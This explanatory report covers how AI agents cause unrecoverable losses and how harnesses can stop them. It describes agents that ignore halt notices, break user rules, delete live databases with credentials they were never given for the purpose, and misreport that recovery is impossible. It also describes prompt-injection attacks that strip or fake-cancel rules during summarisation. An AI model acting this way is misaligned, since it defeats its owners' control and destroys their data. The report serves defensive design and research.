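Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, timed an agent running on GPT-4o in a simulated workplace chat and measured an average of 1.7 seconds between two dependent tool calls. At that pace, an agent makes about 12 more calls while a person spends 20 seconds noticing, reading and typing. If each call trashes 20 emails, the owner loses another 240. Real services can be slower than simulated ones, and models that reason at length take longer per step, but a single call can also do far more damage than trashing 20 emails. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database that a company's customers relied on with one call that took nine seconds.

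A person who reacts within 20 seconds may prevent an agent's next deletions, but not those it has already made. Munirathinam (2026) notes in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* that agents with real credentials often work for minutes without anyone following each step.

Developers can shorten the time a person needs to intervene (T_person) with alerts and a stop button, or lengthen the time before an action takes effect (T_commit) with an approval step or a delay. Lengthening T_commit is more effective because no alert can reduce a person's reaction time to a second or two.

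### Why a typed "stop" can fail

A harness treats most messages typed into the chat as ordinary input and delivers them only at certain points in the loop. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes a default in which the harness lets any running tool call finish, then adds the user's message to the context just before it calls the model again. The message can cancel sequential calls that have not started, but calls requested in parallel all run. Two other settings, "followup" and "collect", hold the message until the run ends. Replit's *Message Queue* describes a similar queue in a coding product, where messages wait for the active turn to finish unless the user moves them forward. A user who types "stop" into such a queue at the start of a 40-minute run may wait 40 minutes for an answer.

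Once a halt message arrives, it is one more piece of text for the model to weigh against its task. Munirathinam asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to run a read-only health check on a server and sent a halt notice after the first or second command. The agents did not stop in any of the 40 runs, and issued about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the task. No agent mentioned the notice in its final message when it appeared in a command's output, but all 20 agents that received it as a message in the conversation did, despite having finished the task. In the same set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of runs.

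A model has some reason to ignore a halt notice in command output, because attackers also hide instructions there, but that reason does not apply to a notice in the conversation. Still, the percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would respond to "stop deleting my emails", because the task was harmless, the notice was a formal text rather than an alarmed user's order, and all three models have successors. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports a similar problem in six strong models on longer web tasks. After a user added to, revised or withdrew a request, the agents often carried on with outdated assumptions, although the updates generally improved their success.

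Once a script starts, it runs without the model. If the agent writes a short program that trashes 10,000 emails one by one, the harness processes a single tool call, and the model makes no further choice until the program ends. Commands can also run in the background. In OpenClaw, if a user interrupts the agent while it waits for a background command, only the wait ends, and the command keeps running.

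OpenClaw therefore has a separate stop command, "/stop", which bypasses the model and cancels the run. The program also treats some plain phrases as stop commands, but only when the phrase is the whole message. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed without effect during the inbox incident. A longer sentence, such as "please stop, those are my tax records", still goes to the model as text, and the documentation warns that such a request does not confirm that anything has stopped.

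### Three factors between a broken rule and a loss

Three things have to happen before an agent does something its user has forbidden. The rule has to fail, either because it is missing from the context or because the model ignores it. The agent then has to attempt the forbidden action, and nothing may block the attempt. The chance of harm is the product:

P(harm) = P(rule fails) × P(attempt, if the rule fails) × P(no block, if the agent attempts it)

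Because each factor is conditional on the one before, the formula holds even when the events are related. In Wang and colleagues' simulated inbox, compaction removed the rule in 75 per cent of sessions, the agent deleted emails in 37 per cent of those, and the harness blocked nothing:

0.75 × 0.37 × 1 = 0.28

A check that blocked 95 per cent of unauthorised deletions would lower this figure to 1.4 per cent. Keeping the rule in every summary would bring that particular figure to zero, but the agent would still sometimes ignore the rule.

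| Remedy | What it lowers |
|---|---|
| Keeping the rule outside the compressed history | The chance that the rule is missing |
| Fixing the plan before execution | The chance that the agent attempts the action |
| Approval by a person, or a check in code | The chance that nothing blocks the action |
| Sandboxes and limited credentials | The chance that nothing blocks the action |
| Stop controls | The chance that nothing blocks the action, but only for later actions |
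| Backups | The size of the loss, not its probability |

Delayed deletion also belongs with the backups in most cases, because the agent's command succeeds and somebody has to reverse it.

Safeguards differ in how many kinds of failure they cover. Preserving rules helps only if someone has stated a rule that fits the case. Blocking the action works even if no one stated such a rule, and a good backup helps whatever the cause. This matters because compaction is not the reported cause of the best-known real incidents.

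### Three deletions by coding agents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

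The only evidence of how fast the agent acted is its own statement, quoted by Fortune (2025), that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data by hand. Neither account mentions compaction, which could have occurred because Lemkin had worked with the agent for more than 100 hours. However, he had repeated the freeze instruction so often that losing one early message is unlikely to explain the agent's actions. The freeze was also only a written instruction. The development and live versions of the app shared one database, and according to SaaStr, a true freeze was impossible to enforce on Replit at the time.

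In the next case, no one had to break a rule. On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a website on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a "state file" listing what it manages. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform began to build duplicates of everything. He cancelled the command after it had created some of them and told the agent to remove only the duplicates.

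While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the live course platform he also ran. The agent then wrote that it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner than deleting items individually. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue. The command deleted the network, the servers and a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic snapshots. Fortune (2026) likewise traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

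All this took about an hour from the first deployment, although Grigorev does not give a time for the final command. AWS found a snapshot that he could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. He does not mention compaction, and the swapped state file is enough to explain the loss.

The nine-second deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when a login failed. It searched for another credential, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The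 volume held the live database, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had finished long before then. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the whole database, Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

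Crane does not mention compaction either. When asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against unrequested destructive "git" commands. This does not prove that the rule was in its context nine seconds before the deletion, for the same reason that Yue's agent could not settle the question afterwards. The rule's wording is more informative, because deleting a storage volume over the internet is not a command in git, a program for managing versions of code. A person would see that the rule's purpose covered the deletion, but a literal check for forbidden git commands would have allowed it.

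These accounts come mainly from the people who lost data, and they became known because the losses were dramatic, so they are not evidence of how often agents delete live data. They do show that agents can cause such losses without forgetting anything. In all three cases, the agent had working access to live data that it did not need to delete for its task.

### How approval becomes a habit

Requiring a person to approve each action gives them as much time as they need to review it before the commit point. This works only if they read the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people facing constant requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

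Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's own product approved 97 per cent of requests to run a command or use a tool. This alone does not prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them. Plans are rarer, and a person can judge them by their intended result.

Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of active command-line users had written their own rule to let some commands run without a request. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do nearly anything.

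A controlled test measured attention more directly. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose. At one point in each session, the firm replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. But low stakes do not easily explain the fall during a session, because the stakes did not change.

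A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands lowers the last of the three factors in the product from 1 to 0.864. This would reduce the 28 per cent in the inbox example to only about 24 per cent, or to about 27 per cent if the reviewer had already answered 50 requests.

People pay less attention to approval requests over time because they have little reason to keep checking them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves all 1,000 without reading them is right 999 times and saves time on each. A dangerous command can also differ from a safe one by only a few characters in a folder's path. In interviews and other preliminary work with 12 users, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people could describe lapses in their oversight but might not recognise one as it happened.

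People who read an approval request carefully can still lack the information they need to judge it. Grigorev read that the agent was about to run "terraform destroy", but that command looks the same whichever state file is in place. A useful request would have listed what the command was about to delete, starting with the live database. This suggests asking people only about the few actions that are hard to reverse, and showing them the effect instead of the command. Even with its automatic check switched on, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

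### Acting on a state that has changed

An action that was right when the model chose it can be wrong by the time it takes effect. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent reads a price of $500, spends several seconds producing its next action, and clicks "buy". If the price has risen to $700 in the meantime, the agent exceeds the user's limit even though it applied the rule correctly to the price it read. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Someone who controls the web page or file the agent reads can cause it deliberately by changing the contents between the check and the action.

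Lilienthal and Hong looked for gaps between a check and the action that relies on it in 66 simulated tasks involving banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. In 56 of the tasks, one tool call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it staying the same. They then combined pairs of calls into single tools so that the model did not have to run between the check and the action, which cut the gap from 1.7 to 0.07 seconds.

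The other defences were less effective. Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of tasks with a vulnerable plan from 55 to 53, and an automatic detector found only 14 per cent of the risky sequences in the agent's own plans. With all three defences in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which could easily be due to chance. A vulnerability here means an opportunity for error, so these figures don't measure how often errors occurred.

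In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes in a page misled agents. They ran ten open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. On some pages, the layout changed after loading, for example when an advertisement slid over a link. On others, a price or stock count changed, or a one-time code expired. Every agent failed on at least one of these kinds of change.

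When a page's layout shifted before a click, agents that clicked on screen coordinates hit whatever had moved to that spot. Agents that selected a button by its identity in the page's code often avoided this mistake. Neither method helped when the right button stayed in place but the price next to it changed.

Jiang and colleagues therefore had software record changes to the page while the model was choosing its action. Just before the click, the software checks the record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the gap between the last check of the page and the click from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. But the software monitors only the page, so it cannot detect a price that has changed on the shop's server but not yet on the screen.

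Operating systems deal with the same problem by making the check and the action a single operation, and some online services can do this too. If an order includes a maximum price, the shop can refuse the order when the current price is higher. A deletion request that names the exact version of a file fails if someone has edited the file since.

Longer gaps between checking and acting also matter. Grigorev's agent identified duplicate items under one state file, switched to another, and then deleted the items under the new one. A person's approval can also become outdated. If a user approves "delete everything in this folder" at nine and the agent runs the command at ten, it will also delete any emails that arrived in between. Approving a fixed list of emails avoids this.

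### Stopping the process from outside

A stop control works reliably when ordinary code ends the run, because the model then can't decide whether to continue. Munirathinam added code to a simulated harness that ended the loop whenever a halt notice appeared. It stopped all 120 runs with six different models, compared with 23 per cent when the models received the notice and could decide whether to stop. The 23 per cent figure is more informative, because the code was designed to stop every run.

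A stop control misses different things depending on where it acts. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares several places to halt an agent. If an operator cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find another route. If the model's provider stops answering, the program and any tool calls it has already issued keep running. In both cases, changes the agent has already made in other systems remain.

Even an interrupt on the agent's own machine can leave a command running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a test in which a user pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard shortcut for ending a program, during a 30-second command. The harness reported "aborted", but the command finished and took full effect in all three attempts. Joshi also scored a harness of his own against a 30-item checklist. It failed the item on stopping, even though it started no new tools after a stop.

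Stopping an agent completely therefore requires ending the harness, every command it has started and any background jobs, then revoking the agent's credentials in case something is still running on another machine. The user also has to be able to reach the stop control, which Yue could not do from her phone.

Stopping an agent halfway can also cause damage. When Grigorev cancelled the first Terraform command, some duplicates already existed, and the attempt to clean them up led to the deletion. Whoever stops an agent needs to know what it has done so far. One of Joshi's rules helps with this by requiring the harness to record each action with outside effects before running it, so that the record survives even if the program stops partway through.

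### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox blocks commands that try to reach anything off limits, without anyone having to react. Separate accounts and databases do the same for outside services. After the Lemkin incident, Replit began giving each app separate development and live databases and restricted the agent to the development one by default. With that separation, the same destructive commands would have affected only test data.

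PocketOS had a separate test environment too, but a credential for the live system was in a file the agent could read. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete storage. He blames Railway for not offering credentials with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab replies that Railway does offer credentials limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that its set-up page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a credential gave too much access. They agree that an environment is separate only if the agent cannot find a credential that works outside it.

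Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the internet or the host machine work poorly in them. Sandboxes also cannot protect what the agent needs for its job. An agent that cleans up a mailbox must have access to it. The owner can withhold permission to delete emails permanently, but any permission that lets the agent archive the right emails also lets it archive the wrong ones.

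### Backups, delayed deletion and repairs

A backup helps only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. Grigorev's snapshots were deleted along with his database, and PocketOS's volume backups were deleted along with the volume. In both cases, the data was recovered from copies kept by the hosting company, which the customer could not see and had not planned for.

Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night a program restores the latest one to a new database and runs a simple query on it, because an untested backup may not work. Restoring from a nightly backup can still lose up to a day of changes, and it takes time. PocketOS eventually got all its data back, but on the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings.

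Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake and respond. Railway's website already waited 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, but a request sent directly by a program took effect at once. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for programs and gave the agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deletion of the backups.

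The protection fails if nobody checks within 48 hours, or if the agent can also empty the trash. It covers only deletion, so if an agent overwrites correct prices with wrong ones, the owner needs an earlier version of the data to restore them. The service also still goes down as soon as the volume becomes unavailable.

Some actions cannot be undone, but a later action, called a compensating step, can offset some of the harm. A company can refund a wrong charge, cancel a booking or replace a leaked password, but by then the customer may have paid an overdraft fee or someone may have used the password. Engineers can prepare by writing the compensating step before they allow the action, and by having the agent take irreversible actions last, when it has had the most chances to discover a mistake.

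A sent email is hard to undo. The user can send a correction, but the recipient may already have read a confidential price or a rude remark. Killing the agent, restoring the mailbox or deleting the sender's copy does not remove the recipient's copy. The harness can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes and show them to the user, who can cancel them in that time. This delays urgent replies and does not help if the user is away from the screen.

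## Keeping instructions outside the compressed history

A harness can protect a standing instruction from compaction by storing a copy outside the history being summarised and adding it back to the context afterwards. Developers can add this to an existing agent with little work because the model still chooses and issues every action. In experiments, it prevented most or all of the violations that followed compaction. It does not guarantee that the model will obey the instruction, since agents sometimes break rules they have just read.

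All versions of the remedy change how the harness builds the context after compaction. If H is the older history and S is the set of protected rules, the new context is

C = S + summary(H) + recent messages

Some harnesses put S last. The versions differ mainly in who writes S. A developer can write it before the session, the owner can keep it in a file, or a second model can collect it from the conversation.

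### System messages that survive compaction

A system message is text from the developer at the start of the context. Many harnesses summarise only the conversation and place the unchanged system message in front of the summary, so rules in the system message are never summarised.

Chen tested how much this placement matters by giving three models the same company rules in four ways and then compacting the history. Compaction did not raise the violation rate when the rule was in the system message. The rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool result.

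The drawback is that someone has to write the system message before the session starts, so a user who thinks of a new rule halfway through an email job usually cannot add it to the message. Claude Code, for example, accepts additional system text only at launch, and Anthropic considers this option better suited to scripts than to interactive use.

### Files that the harness reloads

Users can add rules during a session by saving them to a file, called CLAUDE.md in Claude Code. The harness loads this file into the context when the session starts and reloads it from disk after each compaction. It does not reload instructions that the user only typed into the chat, so Anthropic advises users to move any that have to last into the file.

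A CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder is reloaded after every compaction. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, one in a subfolder is lost until the agent reads a file in that subfolder again, and a rule that applies only to certain files is lost until the agent reads one of those files again. A ban on deleting a folder therefore belongs in the main folder's CLAUDE.md, since an agent could delete the folder without reading any file in it.

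OpenClaw works in a similar way, according to *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass* by VelvetShark, who helps maintain the program. OpenClaw reloads files such as AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md from disk, but by default it truncates any file longer than 20,000 characters, so a rule at the end of a long file can disappear even without compaction. Helper agents that the main agent starts receive AGENTS.md but not MEMORY.md. A user can check what the harness has loaded with the command "/context list".

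Before compaction, OpenClaw also reminds the agent to save important information not yet written down to its memory files. The model decides what is important, so it can omit a prohibition, just as it can from a summary. The reminder can also come too late. With a 200,000-token window and the default settings that VelvetShark describes, it comes at 176,000 tokens, and one large tool result can push the context past the limit before the agent has saved anything.

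Saving the entire history to a file is a weaker protection than reloading the rules. Salle and colleagues tested a harness that wrote a full copy to disk and gave its location in the summary. The copy contained every rule, but the agent had to decide to open it. With this method, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench also fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

### Pinning rules word for word

Constraint pinning protects rules wherever they first appeared, including in a chat message or a company document. Chen describes the procedure as follows:

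1. The harness copies each rule into a separate buffer.
2. At compaction, it summarises the rest of the history and leaves the buffer alone.
3. It inserts the buffer's text, word for word, into the new context.
4. It checks that the new context still contains the rules.

In the main experiment, ordinary compaction led to violations in 30 per cent of runs. Pinning brought the rate back to 0 for all seven models. The rate was also 0 with each of the four compaction strategies. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than half a per cent of a 10,000-token history. The buffer held the right rule in all nine scenarios, so these results don't measure how reliably the harness finds a rule.

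A protection could also reach zero violations by making the agent refuse everything, so Chen tested seven permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit. Agents completed 99 per cent of these with the rule pinned and 90 per cent with the full history, which included the rule. The rule may be easier to apply correctly alongside a short summary, but the difference was only about seven runs out of 84.

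Pinning also protects rules from attackers who put text in a web page or email telling the summariser to leave out policy notes. Without pinning, the most effective wording Chen found for each model raised violations to 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The attack cannot remove a pinned rule, because the summariser never handles the pinned copy. Chen tested pinning against two simpler attacks, and violations stayed at 0.

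### A second model that collects rules

A harness can pin a rule only if something identifies it. Wang and colleagues gave this job to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, without any extra training. It runs after every user message and keeps a list:

1. It reads the new message, the assistant's previous reply and the current list. The reply helps it interpret phrases such as "do that going forward".
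2. It asks whether an instruction would still apply if the user raised an unrelated subject several turns later. If this is unclear, it records nothing.
3. It rewrites each new rule as one sentence, stores it with a short quotation as evidence, and skips duplicates.
4. After compaction, the harness adds the list to the end of the summary.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the list contained the rule and whether a model then acted on it. In the second test, the model chose between two responses, one of which broke the rule, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

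| Type of session | Rules in the list | Compliance with the full history | Compliance after compaction | Compliance after compaction, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agent | 93.7% | 65.1% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research agent | 95.1% | 70.7% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot | 90.3% | 59.2% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Models followed the rules much better with the list than with the full, uncompressed history. In the full history, the rule was in the first message, about 100,000 tokens before the question, whereas with the list it came immediately before the question in a much shorter context. The same pattern appeared when models could write freely and call tools. For six of the rules, compliance was 73 per cent with the full history and 99.7 per cent when the researchers placed the rule after the summary themselves.

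The extractor was least reliable with rules about what the agent may do, the kind Yue gave. It caught 88 per cent of these on average and 83 per cent in chatbot sessions, compared with 97 per cent of preferences. It takes at most about 13 seconds in total to process the user messages in a 100,000-token history.

### Asking the summariser or repeating the rule

Asking the summariser to preserve rules helped less than using the extractor. Wang and colleagues added a request to Anthropic's summarising prompt to keep every constraint that should govern later responses. In chatbot sessions, this raised the share of rules that survived from 1 to 25 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3 to 38 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The extractor caught 90 per cent in the same kind of session. Claude Code and OpenClaw both let users tell the summariser what to focus on. This is worth doing, but it has the same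 weakness because it also relies on instructions to the summariser.

Users can also repeat the rule themselves, which more than halved the number of sessions with a deletion in the simulated inbox. However, they have to notice each compaction and repeat the rule after it. VelvetShark suggests triggering compaction by hand before giving new instructions, so they stay in the context word for word for as long as possible.

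### What current products keep

The documentation of major products now separates text that returns after compaction from text that may not.

| Product or component | What returns after compaction | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | System prompt, main CLAUDE.md, the start of the agent's own memory file | Instructions given only in chat; rules for particular folders or files, until the agent opens a matching file |
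| OpenClaw | Files such as AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md, recent messages | Older chat instructions; text beyond the file size limits |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | System messages | Rules from the conversation or the agent's memory |
| AutoGen's buffered context | The latest messages | Everything older, including a rule in the first message |

OpenClaw also repeats part of AGENTS.md after compaction. By default, it reinserts the sections headed "Session Startup" and "Red Lines", but an operator can choose others or none, according to OpenClaw's *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*. Docker's agent software instead lets a user view the latest summary word for word to check whether a rule is still there, according to *Managing Context & Compaction*.

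Tests of these defaults are scarce and mostly cover the components that do not protect rules. Chen ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash 20 times with AutoGen's buffered context, and it broke the rule every time. With LangMem's standard summarising component, it broke the rule 95 per cent of the time. Salle and colleagues examined real Claude Code sessions, which show how well its summaries keep constraints. None of these studies tested whether a rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md changes what the agent does after compaction, so the case for those files rests on how the software works and on Chen's results for similar methods.

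### Unstated and outdated rules

A harness can preserve only rules that someone has stated. If a user mentions a legal dispute with a former client, a human assistant would probably stop deleting that client's emails, but the message contains no instruction for the harness to pin. Chen excludes implicit rules for this reason. Wang and colleagues' extractor also looks for rules only in the user's messages, so it would miss a company policy that the agent found in a document.

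Rules can also change during a session. Two of the 15 rules in Wang and colleagues' tests contradict each other: one requires the assistant to act without asking for confirmation, and the other requires it to wait for approval. Each test used only one rule, but a real user might give the first in the morning and the second after a mistake in the afternoon. The extractor, as described, adds new rules but never removes old ones, so both would stay on the list. Instructions kept in files can conflict too. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose between conflicting instructions arbitrarily, and Claude Code has a command that searches for outdated and conflicting rules.

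Approvals are even harder to preserve, because they usually cover only part of what a rule forbids. If the user says "don't delete anything until I confirm" and later confirms deleting 20 newsletters, the harness has to store the approval with its limits. If it keeps only the rule, the agent will ask again, which is annoying but safe. If it keeps only "the user approved deletion", the agent may delete everything. In tests, agents have already caused this kind of harm by applying a saved note about skipping confirmation to much riskier work.

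A better list would record when the user gave each rule, what it covers and what ends it, and would mark replaced rules as inactive. A person or a model would still have to decide whether "go ahead" refers to one email or the whole folder, and a model can get this wrong.

### Who can cancel a rule

If users can withdraw rules, the agent needs a way to verify that a withdrawal is genuine. Chen tried to cancel pinned rules with false messages. When a cancellation notice appeared in a tool result that the harness then summarised, the agent violated the rule in 2 per cent of runs. A message posing as an operator update in the recent part of the context led to violations in 17 per cent. Labelling the pinned rule as one that no conversation or tool result could override reduced this to 10 per cent, but with 60 runs per condition, the drop could easily be chance.

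An email agent is exposed to this attack because it reads text from strangers all day. Chen explains that the model receives both the rule and the supposed cancellation as text and cannot reliably tell who wrote each. The remedy is to let people change rules only through a channel the model cannot write to, such as a settings page that requires the owner's password.

Rules in memory files are often unprotected from the agent because it can edit those files. VelvetShark reports that after the inbox incident, Yue's agent added a rule to its own MEMORY.md requiring explicit approval before bulk operations. That rule would survive compaction, but the agent could still delete it. Owners can reduce the risk by keeping important rules in a file that the agent's account can read but not change.

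### When the agent ignores a preserved rule

In the simulated inbox, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the user repeated the rule, which is the clearest evidence that preserving a rule is not enough. But this test was harder than the extractor's two-option question, because the agent kept working after the reminder, sometimes for another 100,000 tokens, and could delete something at any step. The rule also moved further back in the context as the session continued.

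A harness could counter this last problem by inserting the rule on every pass instead of only after compaction. At 47 tokens per insertion, this would add 23,500 tokens over 500 passes, less than a quarter of what the model reads in a single pass over a 100,000-token context. Neither Chen nor Wang and colleagues tested this approach. It would also leave the summary unchanged, so the rule could still conflict with a mistaken description of the task, as it did in the inbox test.

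The inbox figures allow a rough estimate of what an extractor would achieve there. Suppose it catches 88 per cent of rules about actions, and that agents delete emails in 13 per cent of sessions with the rule and 37 per cent without it:

0.88 × 0.13 + 0.12 × 0.37 = 0.16

Unauthorised deletions would fall from 30 to about 16 per cent of sessions. In nearly three quarters of the remaining cases, the agent would have had the rule in its context, so even a perfect extractor would reduce the figure only to 13 per cent.

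Long lists of rules may reduce compliance further. Chen found no violations when the relevant rule was pinned among 15 others, but instruction files can be much longer. Anthropic recommends keeping them under 200 lines because longer files "reduce adherence", and calls their contents "context, not enforced configuration". It tells users to write a hook instead for any action that Claude must never take.

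## Separating planning from execution

Even when a rule survives compaction, the model can still choose a forbidden action at any step. Plan-then-execute removes most of those choices by having a planner fix all the steps before the first one runs. An executor then carries them out and cannot add more. The protection depends on how strictly the software enforces the plan. An agent can easily ignore a plan that is only text in its prompt, but if ordinary code runs the plan, no new step, such as a deletion, can be added partway through. The design is less flexible than the bare loop, and it does not correct a plan that was wrong from the start.

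### How plan-then-execute works

Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe the parts of the design, which work in this order:

1. The planner, usually a strong language model, receives the user's request and the list of available tools. It has not yet read any email, web page or file.
2. It writes a complete plan in a format that software can read, such as a list in which each entry names a task and the tool it needs.
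3. A verifier checks the plan. This can be a person, another model or code that applies fixed rules.
4. The executor runs the steps and passes results from one to the next.

In the ordinary loop, the model samples a new action from the whole context at every step. Here it samples once, before anything has happened:

P ~ π(P | request, tools)

a_t = E(P, r_1, ..., r_(t−1))

If ordinary code executes the plan, the results so far can supply values for later steps or select a branch that the plan already contains, but they cannot create a new step.

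The planner reads the user's rules in a short context, alongside the request, before compaction can remove them. The verifier sees every intended action before the first commit point. Verification matters a great deal for actions that are hard to undo, although Del Rosario and colleagues treat it as optional. Users of Claude Code rejected a far larger share of plans than of single commands, which suggests that people judge plans more carefully.

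### Four degrees of enforcement

Developers use the word "planning" for designs that offer very different protection.

| Design | What chooses the next action | Can the agent take a step outside the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan placed in the prompt | The same model, after reading the plan | Yes |
| Fixed plan run by a second model | Code selects the step, and a model decides how to carry it out | Yes, within the tools available for that step |
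| Plan compiled to a program | An interpreter, which may call a model to process data | No |
| Fixed workflow with no model at run time | Code that someone wrote or approved earlier | No |

The first design is common in coding agents, whose system prompts contain instructions to find the bug, reproduce it, fix it and test the fix. In the second, as Del Rosario and colleagues describe it, the executor can be anything from a small model to a complete agent with its own loop. Using a complete agent brings back much of the original problem inside each step.

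In the third design, a model writes a program for the task, and an interpreter (software that runs the program line by line) makes the tool calls. Models can still read an email or summarise a review, but they cannot call tools. The fourth design uses no models at run time. A mail filter that archives newsletters after 30 days works this way, whether a person or a model wrote it. This design is the most predictable of the four, but it cannot judge whether an email "looks important".

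### From saving tokens to resisting hostile text

Early research on separating planning from execution mostly aimed to reduce costs. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) splits an agent into a planner, a worker and a solver. The planner writes all the steps at once, using placeholders such as #E1 for results it does not have yet. The worker calls the tools and fills in the placeholders, and the solver writes the answer from the plan and the results.

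This saves tokens because the harness no longer resends a growing history on every pass. Suppose the instructions take b tokens, each step adds s tokens, and the task needs k steps. The total input is roughly

loop: k·b + s·k(k − 1)/2

ReWOO: 2b + k·s

With b = 1,000, s = 200 and k = 50, the loop reads 295,000 tokens and ReWOO reads 12,000. In tests with GPT-3.5 on six public benchmarks, ReWOO used 64 per cent fewer tokens than the ReAct loop, and its accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher. The question-answering and reasoning tasks in these benchmarks took only about two to five steps, so the results provide little evidence about long sessions or risky actions.

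Later in 2023, *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* introduced LLMCompiler. Hu and colleagues explain that it arranges tool calls in a graph of their dependencies, so that independent calls can run at the same time. AdaPlanner, another system from that period, revised its plans in response to results.

Prompt injection has since made security a main reason to separate planning from execution. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A model that plans and acts in the same loop is badly exposed because it reads the hostile text just before it chooses its next action. A planner that finishes before the agent opens any outside text cannot be influenced this way.

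### CaMeL: a program with labelled data

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025 to stop prompt injection through the structure of the agent, without relying on the model to recognise an attack. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes its main parts:

- The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
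- The quarantined model extracts information from emails, documents and other untrusted text. It has no tools.
- The interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores the results as variables.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a builder's latest invoice to her accountant. The privileged model writes a program that finds the builder's newest email, has the quarantined model extract the invoice number, and sends the attachment to the accountant's address from the contact list. The builder's email contains a hidden instruction to forward all bank statements to a stranger. Only the quarantined model reads that instruction. It could return a wrong invoice number, but it cannot send anything, and the program has no step that opens bank statements.

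A fixed program is not enough if the attack changes a value that the program uses. If the user had asked the agent to send a document "to the address in the builder's email", the hidden text could supply the stranger's address. CaMeL therefore attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and their labels. A policy could refuse to send a private document to anyone not permitted to read it.

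CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that ordinary tool descriptions were inadequate because they did not specify the output format. An agent in a loop can look at a result and work out its structure, but CaMeL needed full descriptions in advance to complete a reasonable share of tasks. Someone has to write these descriptions once for each set of tools.

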